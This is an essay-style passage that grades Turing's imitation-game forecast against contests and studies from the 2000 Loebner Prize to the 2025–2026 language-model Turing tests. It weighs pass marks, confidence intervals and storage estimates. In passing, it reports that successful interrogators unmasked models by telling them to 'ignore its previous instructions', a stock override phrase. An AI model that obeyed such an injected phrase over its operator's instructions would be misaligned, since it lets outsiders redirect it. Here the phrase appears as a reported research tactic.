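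The 1951 prediction is more awkward. It has the same target date as the 1950 forecast, so Turing may only have been restating that forecast for the radio without the numbers. But if so, he thought a computer that fulfilled the forecast would be extremely hard to tell from a man, and so not far from passing.

A passage near the end of the 1950 paper supports this. Turing wrote that he would be surprised if "satisfactory playing of the imitation game" needed more than 10⁹ binary digits of storage, which is the capacity he had specified in the forecast. He could produce about a thousand digits of program a day, he said, so about sixty people working steadily through the fifty years might finish the job if they never had to throw anything away. The sum comes out about right:

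60 × 1,000 × 365 × 50 ≈ 1.1 × 10⁹

Turing was leading up to the suggestion that it would be quicker to build a machine that could be taught like a child, and he did not say how good "satisfactory" play had to be. But he seems to have been allowing fifty years for a machine that plays satisfactorily, not for one that still falls well short. Copeland uses the same word in his Turing Test Principle, which says that whatever plays the game satisfactorily thinks. So in 1950 and 1951 Turing probably expected the computers of 2000 to come closer to passing than Copeland allows. The argument that he expected a much longer wait depends on his one-sentence reply to Newman.

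## Grading the forecast

Turing's 1950 forecast includes a date and a figure, so people can check it without settling what he expected of the test as a whole. Those who have checked it grade it differently, often because they are answering different questions. If Copeland is right that the figure isn't the pass mark, a computer could have missed the figure in 2000, reached it some years later and still not have passed the test.

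### What computers could do in 2000

On 28 January 2000, Dartmouth College hosted the Loebner Prize, an annual contest for programs that imitate human conversation. Six programs competed, and Richard Wallace's Alice came first. Akman and Blackburn (2000), in *Alan Turing and Artificial Intelligence*, reported that the judges were right 91 per cent of the time after five minutes and 93 per cent after fifteen, and that none of them mistook a computer for a human. Turing had forecast that judges would be right at most 70 per cent of the time after five minutes.

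The 91 per cent measures something slightly different from what Turing had in mind. In his game, an interrogator who is wrong about one hidden player is wrong about both, so every mistake means taking the computer for the human. The Dartmouth judges made some mistakes but never took a computer for a human, so they were presumably judging each player separately and mistook a few people for machines.

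Moor, who organised the event, concluded in *The Status and Future of the Turing Test* that both the result and the lack of any serious competitor in sight from AI research disconfirmed Turing's prediction. But Turing had said only that it would be *possible* to program such a computer, and six poor entries can't prove that nobody could have written a better one. The people best placed to do so mostly weren't trying. According to the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, it was generally agreed that entrants designed their programs to win the minor prize for the year's best, not to pass the test. Salon (2003) quoted Moor as writing that many AI scientists worked on projects that had "nothing to do with human linguistic performance".

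The contest is still strong evidence, and Turing was very probably wrong about the date. The gap between 91 and 70 per cent is large, and nobody outside the contest had shown a better program. The programs were not catching up quickly either. Moor saw no dramatic improvement in that year's entries, according to The Dartmouth's *College hosts computer IQ contest* (2000). The language models that eventually did much better needed more text and computing power than anyone had in 2000.

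### Eugene Goostman

In June 2014, on the sixtieth anniversary of Turing's death, Huma Shah and Kevin Warwick ran a contest at the Royal Society in London. The University of Reading's *Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history* (2014) announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had become the first computer to pass the Turing test, by convincing 33 per cent of the judges that it was human. The organisers had set the pass mark at over 30 per cent in five-minute conversations. Warwick had also used a 30 per cent target in 2008. Strickland's *Computers Take the Turing Test for Artificial Intelligence, But Fall Short* (2008) reported that none of five programs reached it, but several came close.

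In 2014, each of thirty judges ran five tests, one with each of the five programs. In each test, the judge chatted with a human and a machine at the same time for five minutes. Imperial College London's *DoC Professor disputes whether computer 'Eugene Goostman' passed Turing Test* records that Goostman fooled ten of the judges. The announcement depended on a single judge, since nine would have been exactly 30 per cent.

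Thirty verdicts are too few to measure a program's success rate precisely. The 95 per cent confidence interval around ten out of thirty runs from roughly 19 to 51 per cent. A program that fooled judges a quarter of the time in the long run would still fool ten or more out of thirty in about one contest in five. Goostman was also the best of five programs, which makes a lucky score more likely.

The judges also did little questioning. The Harvard computer scientist Stuart Shieber (2014), in *No, the Turing Test has not been passed*, reported an estimate by one of the judges, Luke Hunsberger, that a judge might average only four or five exchanges with each hidden player. In a transcript that the organisers later published in *Passing the Turing Test Does Not Mean the End of Humanity*, the judge took two minutes and thirty-five seconds after saying hello to get past pleasantries and apologies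 for bad typing.

Goostman posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy. Its creator, Vladimir Veselov, explained that a boy of that age can claim to know anything and yet reasonably not know everything. In HuffPost UK's *Don't Believe The So-Called Turing Test Breakthrough*, Warwick defended the persona on the grounds that Turing never required the machine to pose as an adult or a native speaker. The article replied that one might as well build a chatbot that poses as a three-year-old and talks in baby talk. Warwick is right that the rules allow such a persona, but it makes the game much easier. It excuses the machine from conversations like Turing's own sample dialogue, in which the machine defends its choice of words in a sonnet.

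Copeland and Murray Shanahan, an AI researcher at Imperial, both objected that the organisers had mistaken Turing's forecast for his pass mark. But Copeland also credited Turing for the forecast in his HuffPost article. He found it interesting to see the prediction "coming true" and thought we could forgive Turing for being "just a few years out". He added that the test itself might not be passed for many years.

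Copeland's grade is generous, given how little the thirty verdicts show. It is also hard to reconcile with the word "possible" in Turing's forecast. Shieber argued that Goostman used the same tricks as ELIZA, the 1960s chatbot: turning the judge's words around, reacting to keywords and changing the subject. Veselov's team began work on Goostman in 2001. If a program of that kind met the forecast, someone could probably have written one by 2000, given enough time and patience, so Turing wasn't late. If such tricks shouldn't count, he still hadn't been proved right in 2014.

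### ELIZA and PARRY

Shieber went further in his book on the test, in a passage that he quoted in 2014. He suggested that ELIZA had arguably fulfilled the forecast some thirty-five years early, because he thought Turing had predicted success only in a test "much simpler than the Test". He had changed his mind since writing *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test*, his account of the first Loebner contest in 1991, which described the same forecast as a prediction that computers would pass the Test.

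Shanahan's candidate was PARRY, which in 1972 convinced 48 per cent of psychiatrists that it was a person with schizophrenia. This is well above Turing's figure, but the psychiatrists were looking for a patient, so strange or evasive answers would not have revealed that it was a program. Shieber retells an old parody of this kind of result, in which an electric typewriter simulates an autistic infant. The typewriter only hums, whatever anyone types, and no expert can distinguish its transcripts from a real infant's.

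Nobody tried ELIZA under Turing's conditions in the 1960s, but the cognitive scientists Jones and Bergen have since done so, using a version of it as a weak opponent in their tests of language models. Interrogators had five minutes to question ELIZA and a human player. ELIZA fooled them in 31 of 133 games, or 23 per cent. The 95 per cent interval is about 17 to 31 per cent, so ELIZA probably falls slightly short of Turing's figure. People in the 1960s might have done worse against it because they had never met a chatbot. But they might also have done better, since some of the recent interrogators picked ELIZA as the human because it was rude or sarcastic, which they didn't expect of an AI.

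### Language models

The first large trial was an online game in 2023 with more than 1.5 million players, who chatted with a single partner for two minutes. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) reports that they recognised bots 60 per cent of the time. Turing's 70 per cent figure doesn't carry over to a game with only one hidden player, so the lower score doesn't confirm his forecast.

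The three-player game is a better match. For *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) recruited 126 psychology undergraduates in San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each interrogator had five minutes to question a person and a computer side by side on a split screen. The median game lasted 4.2 minutes and contained eight messages. Two of the language models, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa-3.1-405B, played under two sets of instructions. One set contained little more than an instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human. The other added the persona of a young introvert who knew internet culture and used slang.

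The journal version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), added 396 fifteen-minute games with 205 new participants, to address the possible objection that five minutes is too short. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5 in these games because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then. For the five-minute games, the table combines the two groups of participants.

| Computer player | Interrogators right, 5 minutes | Interrogators right, 15 minutes |
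|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 27% of 254 games | not tested |
| GPT-5 with persona | not tested | 41% of 150 games |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 44% of 247 games | 44% of 151 games |
| LLaMa-3.1 without persona | 62% of 123 games | not tested |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 65% of 141 games | not tested |
| ELIZA | 77% of 133 games | 83% of 95 games |
| GPT-4o without persona | 78% of 125 games | not tested |

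In these results, both models beat Turing's figure by a wide margin when given a persona. They also beat it overall without one, although the undergraduates, taken separately, still correctly identified the models without a persona more than 70 per cent of the time. The interrogators were ordinary people, as Turing required, and had the five minutes he specified. On this evidence, computers fulfilled the main clause of his forecast by early 2025 at the latest, about 25 years after the date he gave.

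### Whether any computer has passed

The models with personas passed if a computer passes when interrogators do no better than chance. Interrogators chose GPT-4.5 over the real person 73 per cent of the time, which is too often to be explained by guessing. GPT-4.5 evidently matched their idea of a person better than most of the human players did.

Copeland's standard is harder to apply because Jones and Bergen didn't run the man-woman game. GPT-4.5 would fail only if men fooled the same interrogators more than 73 per cent of the time, which would be extraordinary. GPT-5, over fifteen minutes, would fail if men fooled them more than 59 per cent of the time, which is more plausible.

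The best evidence on how well men do comes from *A Rigorous Turing Test*, whose authors include Proudfoot and thank Copeland for his help. They ran both games 37 times each at the University of Canterbury, in separate rooms and with no time limit. Interrogators identified the man and the woman correctly in 16 games, or 43 per cent, so the men fooled them more often than not. They identified the computer, GPT-4-Turbo, in 36 games out of 37. By Copeland's rule, it failed about as badly as a computer can. (One sentence in the paper's results swaps the two scores, but the abstract and the statistics agree on which is which.)

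The paper suggests that shorter time limits may explain why other researchers got better results for computers. Its own data give little support to this, since the length of a game had no significant effect on whether the interrogator was right. Games against the computer lasted about fourteen minutes on average, close to the length of Jones and Bergen's longer games, in which GPT-5 did well. The choice of model and instructions seems a more likely explanation. GPT-4-Turbo was long out of date by the paper's August 2026 version, and it was instructed to answer in formal language, in up to two sentences. Jones and Bergen's interrogators also had little trouble identifying GPT-4o when it had no persona.

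A test in Finland removed the time limit and used a newer model. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected Finnish judges to identify ChatGPT 5.2, because a model has much less Finnish than English to learn from and everyday spoken Finnish differs a good deal from the written language. They had the model write its own instructions. In 36 games, 17 final verdicts were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. Judges cited colloquial Finnish as a sign of the human in 23 exchanges, but were right in only two. The games lasted between 30 and 100 minutes, but judges asked only about five questions on average.

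In her July 2024 entry in the *Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science*, Proudfoot wrote that "no reported test has conformed to Turing's specified parameters". That was before any of these three-player results, but *A Rigorous Turing Test* makes the same complaint about Jones and Bergen. They imposed a time limit, which Turing never did for the test, and they compared the computer with chance instead of with the man-woman game. This objection has some force against their claim of a *pass*, but none against the forecast, because Turing himself specified five minutes there.

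The missing man-woman game may matter less than it seems. The Canterbury men's 43 per cent has a 95 per cent interval of 28 to 59 per cent, which includes chance, so the two standards may give similar results in practice. GPT-4.5's 27 per cent is below that range. The comparison is rough because the people and conditions differed, but it would be surprising if GPT-4.5 failed Copeland's test over five minutes.

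None of these studies had practised questioners test a current model for hours. Small talk featured in 61 per cent of Jones and Bergen's five-minute games, and questions about knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. The most successful interrogators typed something bizarre or told the hidden player to ignore its previous instructions. None of the studies' results would count as a pass under Harnad's lifetime standard.

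### Storage and educated opinion

Turing's storage figure was far too low for the programs that clearly fulfilled the rest of the forecast. LLaMa-3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a language model learns in training. At the usual 16 binary digits each, it needs

405 × 10⁹ × 16 ≈ 6.5 × 10¹²

binary digits, about 6,500 times Turing's 10⁹. Goostman may well have fitted into 10⁹, so anyone who accepts its score as fulfilling the forecast can be kinder to Turing here. A much smaller language model might also do, but none of these studies tested one.

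Turing's forecast about educated opinion had failed by 2000. The special issue that Akman and Blackburn introduced that year included many arguments over whether a program that passed the test would be thinking. One contributor, the philosopher and computer scientist William Rapaport, argued that suitably programmed computers would pass and would think. In *Has AI Succeeded?*, Rapaport (2026) was still addressing a three-way dispute between people who say language models have passed and show signs of thinking, people who say they have passed but aren't intelligent, and people who say they haven't passed.

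The subtitle of Rapaport (2025), *Large Language Models and the Turing Test*, distinguishes the "use of words" from "general educated opinion". Usage has largely changed, since people now casually say that a chatbot is thinking while they wait for its answer. Anyone who says it seriously should still expect an argument. Rapaport's list of positions doesn't include how many people hold each, so it can't show which way most educated people lean.

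| Clause of the forecast | Main evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| In about fifty years | Dartmouth, 2000: judges 91% right after five minutes | Very probably missed |
| At most 70% right after five minutes | Goostman, 2014: 67% right, on 30 verdicts; GPT-4.5 with persona, 2025: 27% right, on 254 games | Perhaps met in 2014, certainly by 2025 |
| An average interrogator | Students and paid online participants | Met in 2025 |
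| Storage of about 10⁹ binary digits | LLaMa-3.1-405B: about 6.5 × 10¹² | Far too low for language models |
| Talk of thinking machines goes uncontradicted | Rapaport's three camps in 2026 | Missed in 2000; usage has changed, opinion is still divided |

Turing estimated in 1952 that no machine would stand a chance for at least 100 years, so a pass before January 2052 would prove him wrong. Taken literally, the estimate has already failed, since people chose GPT-4.5 over a real human being in 73 per cent of games. On Copeland's reading, the machine has to do as well as the men in the man-woman game, and GPT-4.5 has probably done that too, at least over five minutes. If this counts as a pass, Turing was about 25 years too optimistic in 1950 and more than 25 years too pessimistic in 1952. Copeland could still cite the 1952 remark as evidence of what Turing expected, but his own guess in 2014,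 that it might be many years before a machine passed, would also look too cautious.
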